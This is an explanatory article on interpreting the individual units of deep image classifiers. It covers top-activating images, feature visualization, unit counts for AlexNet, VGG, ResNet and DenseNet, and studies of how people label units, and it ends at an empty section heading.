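# Interpreting the individual units of very deep image classifiers at large scale

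## What is a unit, and how is it shown to a person?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tiger shark" or "bedroom". A convolutional neural network does this with many layers of small pattern detectors, which researchers call units. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until the scores fit the labels on a large set of photographs, and the units come to detect whatever patterns help with that, without anyone designing them by hand. To find out what a unit detects, researchers usually show people images that activate it strongly and ask what the images have in common.

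*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gives a typical example, unit 13 in the last convolutional stage of a classifier trained to tell 205 kinds of scene apart. The researchers ran about 200,000 images through the classifier, picked the 60 that activated the unit most, and cropped each to the region that drove the activation. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at the 60 crops, typed the label "Lamps" and marked those that did not fit it. The label fitted 84% of them. Unit 76 in the same stage was labeled "ocean" (93%) and unit 77 "legs" (96%). The training labels named only scenes, so the classifier learned to detect lamps without being given lamp labels.

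The 84% describes only the 60 top-ranked images. It doesn't measure how many lamps fail to activate the unit, or how many other things activate it somewhat less. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) measured both kinds of error in three well-known classifiers. Even the most selective units failed to respond to many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. A label such as "Lamps" is therefore best read as a summary of what activates a unit most.

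The method comes from neuroscience. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and sorted the cells by the patterns that made them fire. Gale and colleagues point out that an artificial network is easier to study this way, because a researcher can record every unit and test far more images than an animal could be shown. Researchers hope to explain a whole network through its units, though the explanation can be only as accurate as the descriptions of those units. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues followed the connections between units and described how a dog-head detector draws on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

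### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network's basic operation, convolution, slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across this grid. A worked example from a Stanford course, *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a filter 5 pixels high, 5 wide and 3 colours deep. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 image values beneath them, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The result is high where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter fits into 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions along each side, so the output is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called an activation map. Each number in the map is an activation. Another step, the ReLU, then sets negative activations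 to zero.

A layer contains many filters, each of which produces an activation map. The network stacks these maps, called channels, like the colour planes of an image. If the first layer has six filters, each 5 × 5 filter in the next layer spans all six channels, so it has 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 weights and detects a combination of first-layer patterns. Between some layers the network also shrinks the maps, commonly by max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each small window. As a result, one position in a late map depends on a large area of the original image, called its receptive field. First-layer filters mostly detect edges at a particular angle or colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters.

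The last few layers are usually fully connected, meaning that each neuron has a weight for every input. The final layer has one neuron per category, and its outputs are the class scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design Zhou and colleagues borrowed for their scene classifier, has 1,000 neurons in its final layer. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from 2012 until about 2020. Li and colleagues tell their students that transformers, a design from language processing, have taken over since 2021.

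### From an activation map to a number or a region

A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, treated as a single detector, or one neuron in a fully connected layer. The network applies the same convolutional filter at every position, so the channel's output is a map of where one pattern occurs in the image. Some authors call the whole channel a "neuron" or "feature map", while others use "neuron" only for one position in it.

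A classifier of ordinary size has thousands of units, and nobody can read a full activation map for each unit and each image. Researchers reduce the map first. Suppose a lamp detector gives the following map, much smaller than a real one, for a photograph of a bedside table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
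| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sixteen activations add up to 24, so their mean is 1.5. Their maximum is 8. Choosing the mean or the maximum can change which images rank highest. If a second photograph gives an activation of 2 at every position, its mean and maximum are both 2, so it ranks above the bedside table by the mean but below it by the maximum. Using the maximum instead of the mean favours a small object in one place over patterns that fill the picture. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) uses the mean, as do later experiments from the same group.

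A threshold keeps the location instead. With a cut-off of 5, only the 7 and the 8 remain. When the map is stretched over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, those two cells cover an upright strip just right of centre, where the lamp presumably stands. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sets a separate cut-off for each unit, at the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images. It enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation and keeps every point above the cut-off. Because the cut-off is relative to the unit's own activations, a unit whose activations are all small still yields regions.

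### ImageNet and Places

Most networks in this field were trained on one of two photo collections, ImageNet or Places. The version of ImageNet used for classifiers has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 object categories, many of them animals. Places contains scenes, in categories such as bedroom or art gallery. Its subset Places205 has 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365.

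The training images clearly affect what the units detect. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues compared two AlexNet networks, an existing one trained on ImageNet and their own, trained on Places205. The ImageNet network had 15 dog detectors among the 256 units of its last convolutional stage. The Places205 network had 15 building detectors and six lamp detectors, each tuned to a particular type of lamp. An object's frequency only partly explains how many units detect it. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with its frequency in a set of fully annotated scenes, but at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object.

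The probing dataset is the set of images researchers use to examine a unit, and it can differ from the network's training data. Zhou and colleagues probed both networks with a roughly equal mix of object and scene photographs. Borowski and colleagues used images from ImageNet's validation set, which the network was not trained on. If a unit detects something absent from the probing dataset, it will seem to detect something else or nothing at all.

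### Top-activating images

The simplest way to show a unit to a person is to show the photographs that activate it most. The researcher runs the whole probing dataset through the network, records one number per image, and keeps the few images with the highest numbers. Zhou and colleagues showed 60 in 2014; the later experiments usually use nine.

Much of a photograph is irrelevant to the unit, so researchers often crop it or highlight the part that matters. Zhou and colleagues found that part by making about 5,000 copies of each top image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch hidden in a different place, and running them through the network. If hiding a patch changed the activation a lot, the patch mattered. Averaging these measurements over a unit's top images gave the size of the area the unit depended on, which was much smaller than the architecture allows. In the last convolutional stage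 of the scene classifier, a position could depend on a square 195 pixels on a side, but the measured squares averaged 72. Network Dissection highlights patches using the thresholded activation map, which takes less computation because it needs no altered copies.

Things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs, and cropping cannot fully separate them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images will show birds, and a viewer cannot easily tell whether the unit is responding to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, point out the same problem with dog eyes, which nearly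 always appear with a dog's face.

### Feature visualization

The alternative is to make an image for the unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, relate the technique to the neuroscientist's search for a cell's preferred stimulus. The best-known recipe is that of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. It starts from an image of random noise, *x*. The program computes the unit's activation *a*(*x*), usually the mean of its map, and then the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the activation. It moves all the pixels a small step η that way:

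*x*_new = *x* + η · ∇*a*(*x*)

Then it repeats the step, often thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient ascent, uses the same calculus as training but changes the image instead of the weights.

Optimizing an image to activate a unit, with no other constraint, produces fine, meaningless texture that activates the unit very strongly but looks unlike any real photograph. The causes are not fully clear, though pooling and filters that skip positions as they slide contribute by leaving a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. A simple remedy that works well is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels, turn it slightly or rescale it before every step. Patterns can then build up over many steps only if they still activate the unit after these changes, which removes most of the noise. Some researchers also blur the image, but this weakens genuine edges too. Others restrict the search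 to the output of a second network that generates realistic pictures. This gives the most lifelike images but makes it hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator.

One image may also show only one side of a unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made an image for a unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier that much of this work examines, and it showed two eyes beneath downward curves, apparently the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together and added a diversity term, a penalty for resemblance. For each image *i* the program tabulates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions. This table, the Gram matrix *G*ᵢ, is a rough summary of the image's textures. The program then maximizes

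Σᵢ *a*(*x*ᵢ) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(*G*ᵢ, *G*ⱼ)

where the cosine is close to 1 for similar tables and the weight λ sets how much difference counts against activation. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves that bent upwards. What they shared was fur. The unit's top photographs agreed, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble a dog's coat.

If λ, the weight on making the synthetic images differ from one another, is too high, the images include features unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. No single value suits all networks, or even all units in one layer, so Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023 searched for a value for each unit. They chose the largest λ at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. One batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card, and wide layers took longest.

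Synthetic images avoid the trouble with feathers and sky, because optimization adds only what raises the unit's activation or improves the diversity term. But they can look like nothing familiar. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants found some synthetic images intuitive but could not match others to any concept they understood, and a few called them exhausting to interpret. Participants also predicted a unit's response better from photographs. Ordinary gradient ascent shows only what activates a unit most strongly, whereas a researcher can also look up photographs that activate it to, say, 70% of its maximum.

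### Units with more than one meaning

Some units, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated concepts. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden resemblance among them. They propose that this happens through superposition, in which the network stores more features than a layer has units by spreading each feature over many units. Each feature is then one of many overlapping directions in the space of the layer's activations. If this explanation is right, no choice of photographs or synthetic images will give a polysemantic unit a single correct label.

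## How do AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet differ in depth, width and number of units?

Much of the research on individual units uses classifiers that appeared between 2012 and 2016, when designers were making networks deeper every year. AlexNet (2012) has eight layers with learned weights and 1,376 convolutional units. ResNet-152 (2015) has 152 such layers and 75,712 units. DenseNet-201 (2016) is deeper still but has only 17,024 units, so the number of units does not depend on depth alone. Each design repeats a different block of layers, which determines how many units there are and what a single channel can represent.

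### The counting rule

These totals count each output channel of every convolutional layer once, regardless of filter size, and include convolutions on side branches. They exclude pooling, normalization, ReLU, sums and concatenations, which only transform or combine existing channels. They also exclude fully connected neurons. AlexNet and VGG-16 each have 9,192 (two layers of 4,096 and the 1,000 class scores), while ResNet and DenseNet have only the 1,000 class scores.

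Depth does include fully connected layers. VGG-16, for example, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

Counts in other papers can differ greatly from those given here. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted 500,000 neurons in AlexNet because they treated each position in an activation map as a separate neuron. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 × 13 positions, so it has 43,264 neurons by their method and 256 units by the rule used here.

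### Plain stacks: AlexNet and VGG

AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, a total of 1,376. The first layer's filters are 11 × 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time. Later filters are smaller. The designers split the network between two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers, so a second-layer unit can combine patterns from only 48 of the 96 first-layer channels, those in its own half of the network.

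For VGG, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used 3 × 3 filters in every layer and stacked more layers, as described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. Two consecutive 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 area of the input, and three cover 7 × 7. With *C* input and output channels, three 3 × 3 layers need 3 × 9 × *C*² = 27*C*² weights, while one 7 × 7 layer needs 49*C*². The three layers also apply the ReLU three times instead of once, which lets them represent more complicated patterns. To check that the small filters helped, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5 × 5 layer. The shallower network's error rate was 7% higher.

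VGG's width starts at 64 channels and doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512. VGG-16 has two layers of 64 channels, two of 128, three of 256 and six of 512:

128 + 256 + 768 + 3,072 = 4,224 units

VGG-16's extra depth hardly enlarges the area of the photograph that a late unit can respond to. After the last pooling layer, each position depends on a square 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 195 pixels wide in AlexNet. VGG-16 uses 13 convolutional layers to reach that size, compared with five in AlexNet, so a researcher has many more intermediate patterns to describe.

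A unit is easy to locate in AlexNet and VGG because one convolution produces each channel and only the next layer takes it as input. ResNet and DenseNet don't keep this simple structure.

### Residual addition: ResNet

Plain networks stop improving beyond some depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper one had a higher error rate (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. In principle a deeper network can always match a shallower one, because the added layers could copy their input, but training did not find that solution.

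He and colleagues made copying the default. In a residual network, or ResNet, a block of two or three layers computes a correction *F*(*x*), and a shortcut adds the block's input *x* back to it:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

If a block isn't useful, training only needs to push its weights towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for its 18-layer counterpart.

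ResNets of 50 layers or more use a block called a bottleneck, which includes 1 × 1 convolutions. These mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. In the first bottlenecks of ResNet-50, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3 × 3 convolution processes those 64, and a second 1 × 1 convolution expands them to 256 again. The three layers have 384 units and need 16,384 + 36,864 + 16,384 = 69,632 weights. The corresponding block in ResNet-34 has two 3 × 3 layers of 64 channels, so it needs slightly more weights (73,728) for only 128 units. Overall, ResNet-50 has about three times as many units as ResNet-34 (26,560 against 8,512), but one pass through it takes only slightly more multiply-add operations (3.8 billion against 3.6 billion).

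### The units of ResNet-50, step by step

ResNet-50 begins with a 64-channel convolution, followed by four stages of bottleneck blocks. The height and width of the feature maps stay the same within a stage and halve from one stage to the next.

The shortcuts complicate the count slightly because some of them contain a convolution. The network can add *x* to *F*(*x*) only if both have the same number of channels, and the first block of each stage increases that number. The shortcut in that block therefore needs a 1 × 1 convolution, called a projection, to widen *x*.

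| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels per block | Blocks | Units in the blocks | Units in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | – | 64 | – |
| Stage 2 | 64 + 64 + 256 = 384 | 3 | 1,152 | 256 |
| Stage 3 | 128 + 128 + 512 = 768 | 4 | 3,072 | 512 |
| Stage 4 | 256 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,536 | 6 | 9,216 | 1,024 |
| Stage 5 | 512 + 512 + 2,048 = 3,072 | 3 | 9,216 | 2,048 |
| Total | | | 22,720 | 3,840 |

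The two totals add up to 26,560. Leaving out the projections gives 22,720, and this omission is a common reason that counts for the same network differ.

ResNet-152 has the same stages as ResNet-50 but repeats the block 8 times instead of 4 in stage 3, and 36 times instead of 6 in stage 4. This adds 4 × 768 + 30 × 1,536 = 49,152 units, for a total of 75,712. The extra units are all in these two middle stages, and the last layer has 2,048 channels in both networks.

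### What addition does to the meaning of a channel

A channel's activation at the end of a residual block is a running total. If a channel enters a block with an activation of 3 at some position, that block adds −0.5 and the next block adds 4, the activation becomes 6.5. The top-activating images for the final channel reflect the whole sum, so they don't show what each block contributed. In stage 4 of ResNet-152, the sum has 37 terms, one from the projection and one from each of the 36 blocks. A ReLU after each addition sets negative totals to zero, so this is not quite an ordinary sum.

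A researcher can instead examine the last convolution inside a block, which outputs only the correction. But a correction may be hard to interpret on its own. For example, a correction that is strongly negative wherever there is grass might cancel a response to grass that an earlier block added.

Labelling every unit in a ResNet also risks describing the same thing many times. Kaiming He and colleagues measured how much the layers' outputs vary in networks trained on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images. The outputs were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and they shrank further as the ResNets grew from 20 to 56 to 110 layers. When each block changes the running total only a little, the same channel at the end of two neighbouring blocks will probably have similar top-activating images. A simple list of block outputs would include both channels, even though only one needs a label.

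Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) noted in *Wide Residual Networks* that during training the error signal can pass through a ResNet's shortcuts and skip the blocks' weights, so possibly only a few blocks learn anything useful, or many blocks each learn very little. They made networks wider instead of deeper, multiplying the number of channels in every block by a factor *k*. Going from *k* = 1 to *k* = 4 in a 40-layer network cut the CIFAR-10 error from 6.85% to 4.97%. It also raised the number of weights about fifteenfold, from 0.6 million to 8.9 million, because widening increases both the number of filters and the number of channels each filter spans. A wide network of 16 layers matched the accuracy of a thin one with about 1,000, so width can replace much of the depth without reducing accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues later included a wide ResNet in their comparison to test whether width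 also makes units easier to interpret.

### Dense concatenation: DenseNet

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, kept the short paths of ResNet but dropped the addition. In their DenseNet, a layer places its new channels next to the old ones, and the next layer takes all of them as input:

*x*ₗ = *H*ₗ([*x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₗ₋₁])

Here *H*ₗ is the operation that layer *l* performs, and the square brackets mean that the channels lie side by side. The DenseNet code in PyTorch, a neural network library, follows the formula closely. It keeps a list of channel groups, appends each layer's output, and joins the whole list at the end of the block.

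Because the old channels remain available, each layer can be very narrow. The number of channels it adds is called the growth rate, and in DenseNet-201 it is 32. Each of these dense layers consists of two convolutions, a 1 × 1 convolution that compresses the input to 128 channels and a 3 × 3 convolution that produces the 32 new ones. The network has four blocks with 6, 12, 48 and 32 dense layers. Between blocks, a transition layer halves the number of channels and shrinks the maps. The count goes as follows:

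- The first convolution has 64 channels.
- The 98 dense layers have 128 + 32 = 160 each, or 15,680 in all.
- The three transition layers reduce 256 channels to 128, 512 to 256, and 1,792 to 896, so they have 1,280 output channels.

About three quarters of the 17,024 total units are outputs of the 1 × 1 compressing convolutions, which feed only the next 3 × 3 convolution. Just 3,136 come from the layers that add to the shared collection.

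The width of a DenseNet's "last convolutional layer" is ambiguous. The final block ends with 1,920 channels, 896 from the last transition layer and 1,024 from the block's own 32 dense layers. The last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920. The width is usually given as 1,920 because the classifier takes all the channels as input, but they come from layers at many depths.

### What concatenation does to the meaning of a channel

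DenseNet concatenates channels, and no later layer adds anything to them, so a channel's top-activating images stay the same until the block ends and a label for it stays equally valid. A channel from the first dense layer of the third block is an input to the 47 dense layers after it and to the transition layer. Each of these layers rescales the channel with its own learned constants and then applies a ReLU, so an activation that one layer sets to zero can still affect another. To explain what such a unit contributes to the classifier's decision, a researcher would have to follow 48 connections, compared with one in VGG.

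To check whether late layers use early channels, Huang and colleagues trained a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and averaged the absolute weights that connect each layer to every earlier layer in its block. The layers spread their weight over many inputs, including very early ones. In the second and third blocks, they gave the least weight to channels from the preceding transition layer, which suggests that many of those channels are redundant. The classifier gave the most weight to the channels produced last. Average weight is only a rough measure of dependence, since a small weight on a very active channel can matter more than a large weight on a barely active one.

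VGG and ResNet generally double their width when the maps shrink, whereas each layer of a standard DenseNet adds the same number of channels, called the growth rate. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) compares this design with one that doubles the growth rate from each block to the next. The variant used its weights less efficiently but did better for a given amount of computation. A DenseNet built that way would have more of its units in late layers, as VGG does.

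### The totals compared

The table also includes GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, which is wider and shallower than DenseNet-201. DenseNet-161 has a growth rate of 48, starts with 96 channels, and has blocks of 6, 12, 36 and 24 dense layers.

| Network | Year | Depth | Convolutional layers | Width at the last convolutional layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 5 | 256 | 1,376 |
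| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 13 | 512 | 4,224 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 57 | 1,024 (joined branches) | 7,280 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 53 | 2,048 | 26,560 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 155 | 2,048 | 75,712 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2016 | 161 | 160 | 2,208 (joined channels) | 20,448 |
| DenseNet-201 | 2016 | 201 | 200 | 1,920 (joined channels) | 17,024 |

A more accurate network does not necessarily have more units or more weights. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 have almost the same error on ImageNet's validation images (21.43% and 21.46%), yet ResNet-152 has more than four times as many units. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, while DenseNet-201, which is more accurate, has about 20 million. Most of VGG-16's weights are in its first fully connected layer, which has 7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096, or about 103 million.

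A different counting rule can even reverse the order. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of blocks with shortcuts. Batch normalization, the kind these networks use, keeps each channel's activations in a steady range during training. In the finished network, it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, the channel has the same top-activating images before and after normalization, so counting a unit in each layer counts the same detector twice.

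In ResNet-50, a normalization step follows every convolution, including the projections. Counting the normalized channels therefore adds another 26,560 units to the 26,560 convolution channels, and the block outputs add 15,104, for a total of 68,224. In DenseNet-201, most normalization steps come before the convolution and apply to all the joined channels, so the same channel is normalized again in later layers. Its convolution and normalization channels total about 130,000. This is nearly twice the ResNet-50 total, although DenseNet-201 has about a third fewer units than ResNet-50 when only convolution channels are counted.

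### Why "layer position" is imprecise

Researchers often want to know whether early or late units are easier to understand. In VGG-16 it is obvious which units come earlier, because every path from the image to the last convolutional layer passes through the same 13 convolutions, but networks with parallel branches have no single order.

The problem is clearest in GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has nine "Inception modules", each with four parallel branches. One branch is a single 1 × 1 convolution. Two others apply a 1 × 1 convolution, followed by a 3 × 3 convolution in one and a 5 × 5 in the other. The fourth applies pooling and then a 1 × 1 convolution. The module joins the branches' outputs, which gives 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels in the first module. Some of these channels are one convolution away from the module's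 input and others are two, although they are all in the same output. A path from the image to the last module's output can contain 12 to 21 convolutions.

Shortcuts widen the range in the number of convolutions along a path through the network. In ResNet-50, the shortest path to the final block's output passes through five convolutions (the first one and the four projections), and the longest passes through 49. In DenseNet-201, the range is four to 200. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the clarity of units against their layer's relative position, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, and noted that this position has no precise definition for layers that work in parallel. Units at position 0.5 in different architectures may have little in common.

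Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison of architectures by examining only the last convolutional layer of each network. That layer holds 19% of AlexNet's units and less than 3% of ResNet-152's, so the comparison leaves out most of the units in both networks.

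## How do people name a unit, and how far do they agree?

The number of units people can name depends on which images they see and what question they answer. In one set of experiments on AlexNet, people accepted a name for three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer. In another, they consistently saw an object in fewer than 5% of the units in that layer and the next.

### The 2014 labelling task

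The "Lamps" label for unit 13 came from a form that Zhou and colleagues gave to crowd workers in 2014. Besides typing a label and marking the images that did not fit, the worker chose one of six categories for the theme:

- simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue)
- materials and textures (wood, a square grid)
- regions and surfaces (road, grass)
- object parts (head, leg)
- objects (car, person)
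- scenes (kitchen, corridor)

Workers could type whatever they liked, because a fixed list of terms might have steered them or left out something interesting. Free text is harder to count, so the researchers had to match the workers' phrases by hand to the object names in an annotated photo collection to find out how many units detected each kind of object.

The form also contained three decoys, images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers had to mark all three as not fitting before they could submit. This stops people who click through without looking, but a worker who studies the images and then chooses a poor phrase would probably still pass.

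### Precision and the 75% cut-off

Zhou and colleagues called the percentage of top images that fit the worker's phrase the unit's precision. For the "Lamps" unit it was 84%.

The distribution of the six categories over the layers includes only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer. Among these, the early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. In the last stage of the scene classifier, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. The other 115 did not, perhaps because training was incomplete or because the network also represents scenes by textures and parts.

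The 2014 paper uses the 75% figure as a filter for these plots. Gale and colleagues, who criticized the approach in 2020, treated that figure as the definition of an object detector.

Precision has a weakness as a criterion because the worker who chooses the phrase also decides which images fit it, so a vaguer phrase can raise the same unit's score. Suppose a unit's top images show 40 dogs and 20 cats. If a worker types "dogs", the unit has a precision of 67% and fails the cut-off, but if the worker types "animals", its precision is 100%.

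### Do other people accept the name?

A second group of people can check the phrase. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) organized such a check in *Network Dissection* so they could compare human names with the labels their software assigned. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure more fully in the longer version of the paper.

The researchers started from the 2014 descriptions, for which three people had each written a short phrase for every unit and said how confident they were. They chose the most common phrase as the unit's canonical description, or the most confident rater's phrase if the raters disagreed. Raters then saw the canonical description next to the images and decided whether it was valid. If it was, the researchers called the unit interpretable.

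In the next round, another group of raters looked at 15 top images with the active patches highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a phrase described most of the patches. The researchers mixed the human phrases with the software's labels without revealing which was which. "Human consistency" is the share of yes votes for the human phrases. The software's labels received a smaller share in every layer, between 37% and 71%.

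The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205. The last column below is the share of interpretable units multiplied by their consistency, a rough estimate of the share of a layer's units whose names pass both checks.

| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Share of layer | Human consistency | Consistency on texture units | Names surviving both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 68% | 49% |
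| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 81% | 37% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 83% | 53% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 81% | 55% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 96% | 69% |

The 91% for the last layer covers only the 194 units that had already passed the first check. Across all five layers, 882 of AlexNet's 1,376 units passed that check, and about 53% of all units would pass both.

Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognizing and agreeing on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures of the lower layers. Zhou and colleagues single out textures as hard to label, but their figures clearly support this only in the first layer, where consistency was 68% for texture units and 92% for colour units. That layer had just 19 texture units, so four or five of them account for the gap. From the second layer on, texture units scored about the same as the average unit or higher.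 Some of the lowest scores come from even smaller groups, such as the four scene units in the second layer, which scored 25%.

Yes-or-no voting is also a fairly lenient test of a label. Raters called one unit in the fourth layer "horizontal lines", while the software labelled it "crosswalk". Someone looking at photographs of crosswalks could reasonably accept either label, but only "horizontal lines" would suggest that the unit also responds to a shirt with horizontal stripes.

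### Do people choose the same words?

Accepting someone else's description of a unit is easier than coming up with the same one independently. Later studies collected several descriptions of each unit and compared them directly.

Hernandez and colleagues built MILANNOTATIONS, a set of human descriptions of units from seven networks, for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Three workers described each unit in one sentence, after passing a short test in which they had to pick the best caption for two units of VGG-16. Each description took about 30 seconds. The researchers warned workers that the highlighted regions might show several different things, so a worker could describe a polysemantic unit without forcing its images into one theme. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts.

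These human descriptions turned out to be a poor standard for judging automatic labels. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compares them with labels from several programs by textual similarity. Giving every unit the same label, "depictions", scored higher than any program's real descriptions. The paper's explanation is that the annotations are noisy and the annotators disagree, so a word vaguely related to everything scores higher than a specific one. The similarity measure may also be partly responsible, since it favored a word that gives no information about the unit.

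Some of the disagreement comes from the images. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) had crowd workers describe features of an image classifier, once in at most three words and once in at most 15. It measured agreement by converting the answers into vectors and averaging the similarity over all pairs of workers, so that "digit" and "number" would count as close. Agreement was higher for the longer descriptions and when the images contained few objects and those objects stood out. Sample answers such as "black fur", "Canid eyes", "facial fur" and "head region" could all describe the same photograph of a dog, so different wording doesn't necessarily mean that people saw different things.

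People also give answers that are too vague to use, even when a unit responds to something ordinary. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named two features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a much larger set. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants saw five top images for each, with the activation of every patch marked as low, medium or high. The researchers removed participants whose explanations of both features were missing or very unspecific. Any agreement measured after such a filter describes only the people who gave a usable name.

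### What people see in synthetic images

In 2020 Gale and colleagues showed people synthetic images, instead of photographs, for AlexNet units and asked whether they saw an object. Recognition reached 71.2% for the output units. People consistently saw an object for under 5% of the units in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer.

The output units serve as a control. Training ties each of them to a named category, and people often identified that category from the unit's synthetic image. So the low figure for the hidden layers can't be explained by synthetic images being unreadable in general. It could still be partly due to the question people were asked, because a unit that responds to fur or to a grid of windows may have a clear synthetic image that nobody would call an object.

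### Hits and false alarms

Gale and colleagues also tested the units as detectors, using two measures from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of images containing the object that activate the unit above a cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for images without the object.

Suppose that 4,000 of 200,000 photographs contain a lamp, and that a unit ranks the photographs as follows:

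| Photographs above the cut-off | With a lamp | Without a lamp | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% | 1.3% | 0.005% |
| Top 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Top 20,000 | 3,200 | 16,800 | 16% | 80% | 8.6% |

A worker who sees the 60 photographs that activate the unit most strongly will type "lamps" and give the unit a precision of 85%. But with a high activation cut-off, the unit misses at least three quarters of the lamps, and with a low one, most of the photographs that activate it have no lamp.

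Gale and colleagues found failures of this kind in AlexNet and in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors. They concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

Gale and colleagues' results are compatible with the high precision that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2014. Zhou's workers judged photographs, which can show a whole lamp even if the unit responds only to the shape of its shade. They could also name any theme, including a colour or a texture, whereas Gale and colleagues counted only objects. Counting only objects explains just part of the gap, because 114 of the 256 units (45%) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer had accepted names that referred to objects. The rest must come from the difference in images and from the criterion, since precision covers only a unit's highest-ranked images. *Beyond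 Top Activations* (2025) extends crowd evaluation past those images.

### Evidence that named units matter to the network

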